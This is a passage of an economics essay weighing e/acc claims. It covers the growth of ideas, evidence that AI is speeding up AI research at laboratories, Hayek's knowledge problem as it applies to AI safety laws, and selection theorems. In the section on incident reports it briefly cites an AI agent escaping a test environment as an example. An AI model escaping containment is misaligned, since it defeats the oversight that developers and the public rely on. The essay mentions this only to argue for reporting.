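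If λ is 1, these figures imply that φ is about 0.8 for chips. Better computers and earlier designs helped engineers a great deal, but not quite enough to maintain the pace on their own. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the growth rate would have halved by the time a chip held 32 times as many transistors.

Becker concludes that Moore's law shows diminishing returns, not accelerating ones. He is right that a fixed amount of research yielded less over time, but the industry kept increasing its research. That increase fits Kurzweil's second loop, in which success attracts more resources, and Andreessen's account of innovation paying for more innovation. However, the extra spending kept the doubling time steady rather than shortening it.

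In Andreessen's account, falling prices drive the next round of growth, but prices may have stopped falling in part of the technology industry. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer who sits on Intel's board, told Becker that the cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations of chips. She still expects the number of transistors on a chip to grow exponentially until the end of the decade, as manufacturers stack them in layers.

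### Steady growth under markets

World output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years, but output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for the past 150. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, shows that a model like Kremer's can explain both facts. Growth could accelerate while extra output led to more people, but the demographic transition closed that route. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that growth has not increased since 1880 and says that diminishing returns to research also make steady growth unsurprising.

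This is weaker support for technocapital than it might seem. Kremer's loop involves people, ideas and food, but does not need firms, profits or prices, so it would have operated among foragers who had none of these. Steady growth, by contrast, occurred in the age of industrial capitalism, when businesses could invest profits in research on a large scale.

E/acc's supporters could point to the 19th century, when industrial capitalism spread and output rose faster than Roodman's model predicts. This is some evidence that markets matter, but organized science was spreading too. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and he tentatively suggests that networks of specialists may have made the new economy grow faster. Figures for total output can't show how much of the growth came from markets and how much from science.

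The record supports a loop that persists. Even 2% growth a year, kept up for a century, makes people seven times richer, and the chip industry shows how rising investment can offset the growing difficulty of research. But for well over a century, the leading economies have not shown the acceleration that Kurzweil's law requires, so history gives little reason to expect a technocapital singularity from the loop as it has worked so far. More people can still move into research, but the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever. Growth could accelerate again if machines took over enough of the research, because output could then buy more machine researchers without the population having to grow.

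## Does AI that helps build AI close the loop?

AI could restore the loop that broke when birth rates fell, because a laboratory can add machine researchers by buying chips and electricity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it further.

Loops like this already exist. Engineers have long used better chips to run better software for designing chips, but that was not enough to shorten the industry's doubling time.

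### The condition for acceleration

In the ideas equation, dA/dt = θ·L^λ·A^φ, research effort L has so far depended on how many people there are and how many of them become researchers. Suppose instead that effort is proportional to the level of technology, so that AI twice as good does twice as much research. Replacing L with c·A, where c is a constant, gives

dA/dt = θ·c^λ·A^(λ+φ)

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is more than 1, growth speeds up as technology improves. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is less than 1, growth slows down, even though the machines doing the research keep getting better.

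The estimates for chips imply accelerating growth. With λ at 1 and φ at 0.8, the sum is 1.8, and each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before. If the first took two years, the next would take 14 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years.

Across the whole US economy, the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much faster. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate from Bloom and his colleagues that λ/(1−φ) is about 0.32. If λ is 1, φ is about −2.1 and λ + φ is about −1.1. Each doubling of technology would then take more than four times as long as the last, so a doubling that took 35 years would be followed by one that took about 150.

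Automating research completely is not enough to guarantee acceleration. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

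### One slow task can hold back the rest

The equation also represents research as a single activity, though AI may learn to do some parts long before others. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, machines gradually take over the tasks needed for production, but a surplus of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. As the automated tasks become cheap, the remaining ones take up more of the spending and limit how fast the economy grows, which economists call a Baumol effect. Depending on how many tasks remain unautomated and for how long, the model can produce a singularity or ordinary growth in an almost fully automated economy.

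Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent writing code and 20 waiting for experiments to run. An AI that writes code ten times as fast cuts the project to 28 days, a 3.6-fold speedup. Even an AI that writes code instantly can't cut it below 20 days, because the experiments still have to run.

Much of AI research consists of experiments, in which laboratories test new methods by training models. This takes a great deal of compute, or processing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 on the final training of models, and the other 90% on experiments and other training that never directly reached a public product. Progress could slow if laboratories run short of compute, data, or people with the judgement to choose which experiments to run.

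AI may also help most with the parts of research that have the least room for improvement. Checking whether a program runs faster is fairly easy, so AI can work on speeding up programs with little supervision. But a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven help of this kind to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

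Making AI cheaper is different from making it more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard models measure both on a single scale. It also mentions a model that compares research to picking apples, where AI can reach only up to a certain height. A laboratory with cheaper AI can pick the low apples sooner, but it needs more capable AI to reach the higher ones.

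### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop from public data. They assumed that AI laboratories had been tripling their research effort every year, and that each tripling had also tripled the efficiency of their algorithms, so training a model to a given level of capability took a third as much computing. For AI to keep up that pace by itself, each tripling of efficiency would have to lead to another tripling of research effort.

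Capability here is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points. To triple research effort, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%, but since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by around 9%. At that rate, seven points multiply research productivity by a little less than two.

The loop is therefore about 60% as strong as it would need to be to sustain acceleration without growth in other inputs. If its strength stayed at that level, and laboratories kept adding people and compute at the old rate, the feedback would still eventually more than double the pace of algorithmic progress, but the pace would then level off.

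Cunningham and colleagues call their 9% a back-of-the-envelope figure. It is based on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and those estimates have been rising. Technical workers in one survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported roughly fourfold gains with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

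### What the laboratories report

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, who interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

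Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

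The 80% estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Other causes remain possible. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress across the industry had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new training method can evidently raise the pace without AI doing the research.

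Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI did double Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers about tenfold. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so the algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner.

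Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, is more cautious. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa inferred from this that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the code was as good as before.

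Cotra's figures also show strong limits on acceleration, since a tenfold gain in labour yields only a twofold gain in progress. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound depends largely on the bottlenecks. METR found none that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

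By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own work, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Then in late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

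Both statements could be true. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. Progress doesn't have to accelerate to fit that description. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help may maintain a pace that would otherwise have slowed, much as extra research spending did for chips. But the October report is better evidence on whether progress has accelerated than Kavukcuoglu's statement, which he made in an interview.

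*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) offers some support for both the loop and its limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated, so progress does not depend entirely on ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a laboratory with unlimited machine researchers could still run short of chips for their experiments.

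### From the laboratory to the economy

A loop inside a few AI laboratories is different from one in the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. If an AI became excellent at making training more efficient but remained mediocre at running a hospital or building a house, research could accelerate while the economy grew much as before.

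The economy could also accelerate even if research alone would not be enough. Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that can replace workers in general, so people can invest output in machine workers as well as in research. Suppose output rises by 1% and people spend 1% more on both. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the extra research eventually improves technology by 0.32%. If machines can do every job, 1% more of them also raises output by about 1%. The total is 1.32%, so each round of growth is larger than the last.

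Today the same sum is below 1. Machines still need people to work with them, so 1% more capital raises output by only about 0.3%. Adding the 0.32% from research gives 0.62%, so each round of growth is smaller than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate once the contribution from capital passed 0.68%.

They also argue that machine workers could multiply fast enough to produce enormous growth without any further technical progress. They estimate that, at 2023 hardware prices, enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. If each machine worker did as well as an average American, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year, doubling in less than three years.

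Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by growth on that scale by 2100. They weigh nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for goods and services provided by people. They find that many of these objections lack numbers, and think regulation could prevent explosive growth but would generally need lasting worldwide cooperation. Their case depends on AI being able to replace workers in most or all tasks, because the Baumol effect would return if AI could not do some essential ones.

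So far, the economic figures are better evidence of an investment boom than of explosive growth. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, helped by consumer spending and business investment in AI, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026). That is fast for a rich country, but at that rate output would take more than 16 years to double. Building a data centre also adds to output straight away, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive.

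Output per hour is a better measure of what businesses gain from AI, and it has not jumped. It was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These figures do not rule out a loop through the whole economy, because it would take longer to appear than one inside a laboratory.

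A smaller commercial loop is already running, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic's share of it rose. The two chip makers in the example of Fisher's theorem show the same effect.

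At a conference in Berkeley in August 2026, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement the core investment case behind the industry's spending, but admitted that AI revenue could not yet support that spending. Bao (2026), writing in Chinese for Wallstreetcn, put Google's spending on data centres and related equipment at about $200 billion for the year. For now, much of the money for further investment comes from investors who expect the loop to close, rather than from profits on earlier investment.

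E/acc's argument depends on the loop running through the whole economy. Technocapital is supposed to join markets and technology, and Andreessen's spiral runs through cheaper goods, higher incomes and new demand. A loop confined to laboratories could produce very powerful AI without any of these economic effects. It could also widen the capability gap between one company and everyone else, which Verdon considers the greatest danger from AI. Anthropic may already be an example. Mowshowitz points out that the company's acceleration is clear only when METR counts its unreleased models.

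## Does Hayek's knowledge problem rule out steering AI?

People might want to steer technocapital whether or not AI makes it accelerate, but Andreessen argues that they could never know enough to do it well. He writes that "Hayek's Knowledge Problem overwhelms any centralized economic system", and counts Hayek among his patron saints. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist who taught at the London School of Economics and shared the 1974 Nobel prize in economics, worked out the knowledge problem during a long dispute about socialism. His target was narrower than Andreessen's.

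### The dispute over socialist planning

In 1920 another Austrian, Ludwig von Mises, argued that a socialist economy could not calculate costs. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells steel and machinery, so they have no market prices. Planners then cannot tell whether a new railway is worth the steel it needs.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises that planners could imitate a market. A central board would set the prices of inputs, and factory managers would find the right prices for their products by trial and error. Most economists thought Lange's side had won, according to Evgeny Morozov's New Left Review essay *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*. They assumed the difficulty lay in computing prices from known data, but Mises and Hayek were asking how anyone would collect the data and keep them up to date. Hayek had contributed two essays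 to a 1935 book on the subject, but he did not get this point across until 1945.

### Tin, competition and ball games

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argues that the people who know the local facts should decide how to use resources. Nobody knows everyone's preferences and every available resource. If someone did, deciding how to use the resources would be a matter of pure logic. But a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts change from day to day, and they are lost in official statistics because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality and location.

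Those people also need to know how their choices fit in with everyone else's, and prices give them most of that information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A food canner who can switch to glass for a little extra money does so, while a solder maker with no good substitute pays more and keeps buying. Glass then becomes more expensive, and its users adjust. Tin goes to the buyers willing to pay the most for it, although no official has ranked them and few of them know why the price rose.

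Hayek allows that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose them. This matters for AI because whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus is much more like a scientific question than a question of local knowledge, such as which steamers are sailing half-empty.

Hayek extended the argument in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). Competition is useful only when people don't know what it will turn up, just as nobody would hold a race if they already knew the winner. Much of the knowledge in an economy is a skill at spotting opportunities, which people use only when prices show them where to look. They can't write this skill down, so a planner couldn't collect it with a questionnaire even if everyone answered honestly.

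The lecture is less helpful to e/acc than its title suggests. In it, Hayek sets aside the question of how competition advances technology. He describes negative feedback, in which people make plans, the market disappoints some of them, and they adjust. He says the market improves the chances that some unspecified person will achieve his own aims, but he denies that it has goals of its own or satisfies the most important needs first. Andreessen says that the techno-capital machine "serves us", and Beff Jezos and bayeslord say that capitalism works for the growth of civilization. Hayek contrasted markets with organizations, and he would have called anything with a single purpose of that kind an organization.

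Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), is about the limits of prediction. Someone who knew the attention, heart and muscles of every player at each moment of a ball game could probably predict the result. Spectators can't find out those facts, but if they know the rules, they can still say what kinds of moves to expect. He calls this a pattern prediction and thinks economists can rarely do better. He advises policymakers to work like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than like craftsmen, who shape every detail.

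### The stronger claim in the e/acc *Notes*

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes a case against control that sounds like Hayek's but draws on control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. Beff Jezos and bayeslord say that regulators' models capture only the first one or two layers of an intervention's effects, and that regulators see only part of the system because information decays on its way up a hierarchy. They also say that society is chaotic, so small errors grow into large ones, and that a hierarchy has no protection against corruption at the top.

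Hayek would have agreed with most of that, but not with the further claim in the *Notes* that officials limited to human-interpretable models would fail "even given full observability". In 1974 he said that once somebody had established all the facts, modern computers should make it easy to derive a prediction. He thought establishing the facts was the insoluble part. The *Notes* thus return to the question of computation, which Hayek had tried to get economists to stop asking.

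The founders could still be right on the point Hayek got wrong. In a chaotic system, a tiny measurement error ruins a long-range forecast, but control does not always require one. A pilot cannot predict turbulence but keeps the aircraft level by correcting each lurch as it comes. The US Federal Reserve, which Verdon offered as a model of light control, adjusts interest rates in much the same way.

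Their argument also implies that if officials fail because they can use only models that humans understand, a government could solve the problem by handing its decisions to an AI. The founders of e/acc presumably don't want that. Hayek's 1968 argument gives them a better reply, since an AI can't process facts that nobody has discovered.

### What Hayek accepted

The knowledge problem is a very strong objection to planning output. A ministry that allocated the world's AI chips would learn little by asking hospitals and universities what they needed, because every applicant would call its need urgent.

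Hayek viewed general rules differently. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that a government could ban poisonous substances or require precautions in their use without damaging competition, if the benefits exceeded the costs. For externalities such as factory smoke, he thought society needed some substitute for the price mechanism. He also wanted the state to protect people against severe poverty, as long as it did so outside the market.

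*The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) adds parks, museums, a role for government in education and social insurance, and temporary subsidies for "certain experimental developments". According to IEA's *Hayek's The Constitution of Liberty* (2016), the character of government activity matters, not its volume. Some libertarians still criticize Hayek for these positions. Block, in *Hayek's Road to Serfdom*, calls him "lukewarm, at best" in his support for laissez-faire.

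Hayek did set conditions for a good rule in *The Road to Serfdom*. It deals with typical situations that anyone might get into, so people can plan around it, and its makers do not know whom it will help. He distrusted officials who could treat each case as they saw fit. Makovi's *The Freedom of the Prices* connects this view of law with Hayek's theory of prices and applies it to "command-and-control" regulation. Such regulation prescribes how firms must do things, which stops them from finding better methods.

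### Two laws on AI safety

California and New York have passed laws that test these conditions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and manage serious risks, and to report safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish such frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

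Neither law requires an official to know how to train a safe model. Each company writes its own framework, using knowledge that its engineers have and the state lacks. Officials don't decide how many models a company may build or what it may charge for them. In these respects the laws are close to what Hayek accepted and very far from central planning.

Incident reports can also convey information that prices can't. The price of tin works so well because its users don't need to know why tin became scarce. But when an AI agent escapes from a test environment, other developers need to know why so they can look for the same weakness in their own systems, and they couldn't learn that from a change in the price of AI. A reporting law can help spread this knowledge, but only if officials pass on enough detail. If they publish only annual totals, they will lose the particulars in the way Hayek described.

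A strict follower of Hayek could still object that the laws are less general than a rule against fraud, because they apply to a few large companies, most of which the legislators could have named. The deadlines also differ, so a company may have to meet two states' deadlines for one incident. The required documents could also become routine paperwork with little useful information. These are reasons to write the laws better, but they don't show that legislators lacked the knowledge to write them.

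The laws are mild too. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold and a far smaller share for the largest laboratories. If the laws make AI safer, it will be mainly because outsiders learn more rather than because companies fear the fines.

### A pause needs different knowledge

Changing the pace of AI raises a harder question, because a government considering a pause must weigh the danger against the harm of delay. It might rely on a pattern prediction, for example that companies in a close race will cut back on testing, without knowing which company will do so or what will go wrong. Hayek would have accepted this as a kind of knowledge, but he would also have pointed out that a pause stops people from discovering things, including which dangers are real.

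Hayek gives more support to Verdon's political objection. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek doubted the wisdom of giving new powers to international agencies before anyone had learned to limit the powers of governments. He thought that until individual freedom was much more secure, a world state might endanger civilization even more than war. An agency that policed computing power worldwide would be well short of a world state, but his worry would still apply. Because the worry is about who would hold power, it would be just as strong if the agency knew everything.

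Hayek also worried that reformers who are impatient to solve a problem tend to make the best method of the day the only one permitted, which prevents people from finding a better one. A law requiring every AI developer to use one safety method would do this, but a subsidy for research on that method would leave others legal.

### Harms without a price

Prices can coordinate people only around costs that somebody pays. Suppose an AI company could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model now instead of testing it for another six months. Early release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would do $5 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $5 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, say $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. It gains by releasing early, even though the expected damage is five times the extra revenue.

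Defenders of the market answer that nobody knows that the risk is 1 in 1,000. A regulator might put it at 1 in 100 and needlessly hold back a useful model, or at 1 in a million and approve a disastrous one. Liability insurance would at least give some people a financial reason to estimate the risk well. But insurers normally work from records of past losses, and an unprecedented disaster has none. The company, the insurer and the state all lack knowledge here, so Hayek's argument does not favour any of them.

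Discovery by competition also depends on people surviving their mistakes. Hayek says that competition brings benefits partly by disappointing people's expectations. When a chip design fails, investors lose money and engineers learn something. If a failure killed millions of people, the lesson would come too late to make up for the deaths. How much this matters depends on how likely such failures are, which is the main disagreement between e/acc and its opponents in AI safety.

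### Large firms and clever machines

Critics of Hayek have long pointed out that capitalism contains a lot of planning. Munger (2023), in *Accelerationism is Terrorism*, recalls a thought experiment by the economist Herbert Simon. A visitor from Mars looks at the earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor sees mostly green, over the United States as well as the Soviet Union, because most people work inside organizations where managers tell them what to do.

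Hayek knew this. The Ideas Letter's *The Race That Never Ends* notes that his later work depends on a distinction between designed orders, such as firms, and spontaneous ones, such as markets. In his 1945 essay, he had already observed that the largest factory relies on outside suppliers for its roof tiles and stationery. A firm's planners can compare their costs with market prices, and they lose money when they plan badly. Simon's Martian therefore doesn't show that one plan could cover a whole economy, but it does count against Andreessen's phrase "any centralized economic system", since much successful economic activity is centralized.

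Morozov discusses a more ambitious argument from the left, that if Amazon and Walmart can use digital data to plan on such a scale, perhaps socialists could too. AI makes this more plausible than it was in Lange's day. A system that monitored every warehouse and shop could pick up local facts without waiting for people to report them, and could revise its plan by the minute. If the knowledge problem were only about collecting and processing data, better machines would keep reducing it.

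They would not remove the part about discovery. Planners can't learn from last year's purchases what people would do with a product that no one has invented. If AI sped up invention, the facts would also change faster, so planners would have better tools but more to keep up with. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), expects machine learning to improve public policy in some areas but thinks simple rules, such as voluntary exchange, will remain its foundation. He considers digital socialism as much of a fantasy as the older kind. His argument helps Andreessen against planners, but it does little to support having no rules at all.

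Morozov also mentions observers who say that investors subsidize digital services so heavily that nobody knows what they really cost, and who call the result "Gosplan 2.0" after the Soviet planning agency. The complaint applies to AI companies that use investors' money to sell services below cost, because their customers have less reason to economize on computing power that someone else might need more. Their prices are a poor guide to what AI is worth, though they will become more informative if the subsidies end.

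### The religion of the engineers

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks Andreessen is wrong to invoke Hayek. Hayek wrote scathingly about the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, an early 19th-century French thinker who wanted an enlightened elite to reorganize society on scientific lines, and called their creed the "religion of the engineers". Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, finds the same faith in Andreessen's manifesto, with its promise of a glorious future and its contempt for anyone who stands in the way, though the manifesto glorifies markets instead of the state. Farrell repeated the charge in American Affairs' *No Exit Opportunities* (2024), extending it to the technocapital singularity and adding that free markets need a state that is both strong and constrained.

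The reversal matters more than Farrell allows. Saint-Simon's followers wanted to direct other people's work, while Andreessen mostly wants governments to leave entrepreneurs alone, and Hayek cared a great deal about that difference. Farrell also concedes that Hayek gave rich elites an important part in guiding progress, which suits Silicon Valley. But Farrell is right about Andreessen's certainty. Hayek defended markets because nobody knows where they will lead, whereas Andreessen is sure that they lead to abundance, and Beff Jezos and bayeslord ask for "faith" in the process. If society is too complex for a regulator to predict, none of them can promise that things will turn out well.

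### Who would do the steering, and when?

A rule that is sound in principle can still fail because of the people who write and enforce it. Public choice economists treat politicians and officials as people with their own interests. One of their main concerns is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Andreessen's firm has hinted at the same complaint about Microsoft and OpenAI, according to American Affairs.

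The danger is real, but its size depends on the rule. If complying with a safety law cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 million in revenue would lose half of it, and one with $500 million would lose 1%. New York's revenue threshold exempts the smaller company. Capture could also weaken a rule, if large developers persuaded officials to accept empty frameworks. The usual Hayekian remedy for both problems is to have few rules, state them plainly and give officials little discretion. A licensing office that approved each model on its merits would give lobbyists many more decisions to influence than a deadline for reporting incidents would.

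Waiting until people understand AI better, as Verdon proposes, would avoid some bad rules, but it runs into a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. When researchers later showed how badly it affected children, refineries and car engines relied on it, and removing it took decades.

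Hayek's argument covers only the first half of this dilemma, which is ignorance. In his example of the tin market, a canner who switches to glass can switch back when the price of tin falls. A society that has rebuilt its hospitals and banks around a particular kind of AI may not be able to switch back. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be mistaken. A reporting rule passes that test, since a legislature can repeal it and lose little. Verdon favours releasing powerful open-source models as a protection against concentrated power, but such a release fails the test because nobody can recall the copies.

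## Does competitive selection favour good technologies?

Even if planners know too little to pick good technologies, competition may not pick them either. Andreessen thinks it will. He calls the market "an exploratory, evolutionary, adaptive system" and says he believes in competition because he believes in evolution. OnlySky's *The blind, dangerous enthusiasm of a ‘Techno-Optimist’* quotes these lines and accepts the comparison, but replies that evolution needs a great deal of suffering and death to produce its beautiful designs. The founders of e/acc go further and appeal to a theorem.

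### What Fisher's theorem proves

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord call the superiority of competitive markets a "byproduct" of Fisher's theorem about variance and average fitness. Fisher's claim was narrower than their version. Gardner (2017) explains in *The purpose of adaptation* that the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that natural selection causes directly, and equates that part with the genetic variance in fitness.

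Both halves of that statement contain a restriction. The variance is "additive", meaning it counts only what each gene contributes on average. If two genes help an animal mainly in combination, the additive variance leaves out some of the benefit, because reproduction shuffles genes and breaks up the combination. Similarly, a company may succeed through a particular mix of people, equipment and timing, and rivals who copy only one of these gain nothing.

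The other restriction matters more for e/acc. To isolate the direct effect of selection, Fisher held each gene's effect on fitness constant and treated everything else as a change in the environment. Frank (2026) reports in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that in 1941 Fisher emphatically denied ever having written about the overall course of average fitness. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021), the mathematician John Baez gives the full calculation, which splits the change in average fitness into two terms. The first always equals the variance, and the second depends on how each type's fitness changes as the population changes. The second term vanishes only in special cases, such as when every type has a constant growth rate, as the two chip makers growing by 10% and 0% a year did.

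Average fitness can fall if growth rates are not constant. Suppose that no chip maker advertises and all of them grow by 10% a year, until one begins to advertise. Advertisers always grow two percentage points faster than other firms, but the more firms advertise, the more each has to spend to win a customer. Once they all advertise, this extra cost has taken ten points off everyone's growth, and the industry grows by 2% a year. Average growth has fallen from 10% to 2% even though selection favoured the faster-growing firms at every stage, consistent with the theorem. This is a simple multipolar trap, and Gardner describes the same result among animals that gain by behaving selfishly.

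Fisher expected such losses to be common. According to *Host–parasite coevolution*, he thought that the evolution of other species was probably a more important cause of a worsening environment than changes in climate. He expected it to roughly cancel the gains from selection. A fox that runs faster catches no more rabbits if the rabbits run faster too. Baez concludes that variance in fitness causes change, but not necessarily progress.

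### What happens to everything else

Fisher's theorem is about fitness alone. The American scientist George Price, who worked out in 1972 what Fisher had meant, also found an equation for the change in any other trait. If w is the growth factor of each type, z is the trait and a bar marks an average, then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The first term measures selection. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between growth and the trait, which is positive if types with more of the trait tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. The second term measures how much the trait changes within each type, with faster-growing types counting for more. The equation doesn't refer to genes, so it applies equally well to products.

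Suppose two designs of an AI companion app have 50 users each. The first is hard to put down. Its user base grows by 20% in a year, and it gives each user one unit of welfare. The second keeps the same number of users and gives each of them three units. After a year, the first has 60 users, or 54.5% of the total, and the second has 50, or 45.5%.

The average growth factor rises from 1.10 to 1.109. The increase equals the variance in growth (0.01) divided by the average (1.10). *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) shows that the theorem takes this form over a whole generation. Average welfare falls from 2.00 to 1.91 because the covariance between growth and welfare is −0.1, which divided by 1.10 gives a drop of 0.09. Selection raises average growth, but it raises average welfare only if welfare is positively correlated with growth. If the designs had swapped their welfare figures, average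 welfare would have risen to 2.09 with the same growth rates.

If the ten newcomers in this example had no app before, a defender of the market could rightly point out that nobody is worse off and total welfare has risen from 200 to 210. But if the market were fixed at 100 users and the first design had grown by taking users from the second, total welfare would have fallen to 191.

The second term of the equation offers a better defence. Designers can improve a product that people already use, without waiting for selection. If they made both apps better by 0.1 units during the year, average welfare would end at 2.01, slightly above where it began. The two terms also correspond to two ways a general rule can help. A law that makes firms pay for harm slows the growth of harmful designs, while a safety standard changes the designs themselves. Legislators can do either without choosing the winning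 product.

For many goods, the correlation between sales and welfare is probably strong. People who buy a drill soon find out whether it works, and they tell their friends. The correlation is weaker when buyers can't judge what they are getting or when someone else bears the cost, and it may be negative when a product sells because people find it hard to stop using it. So how well sales measure welfare has to be assessed market by market.

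### Do markets select the best firms?

Economists turned to evolutionary arguments because their models assumed that firms maximize profits, though real managers lack the information to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed that selection could replace this assumption. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though none of the drivers planned anything.

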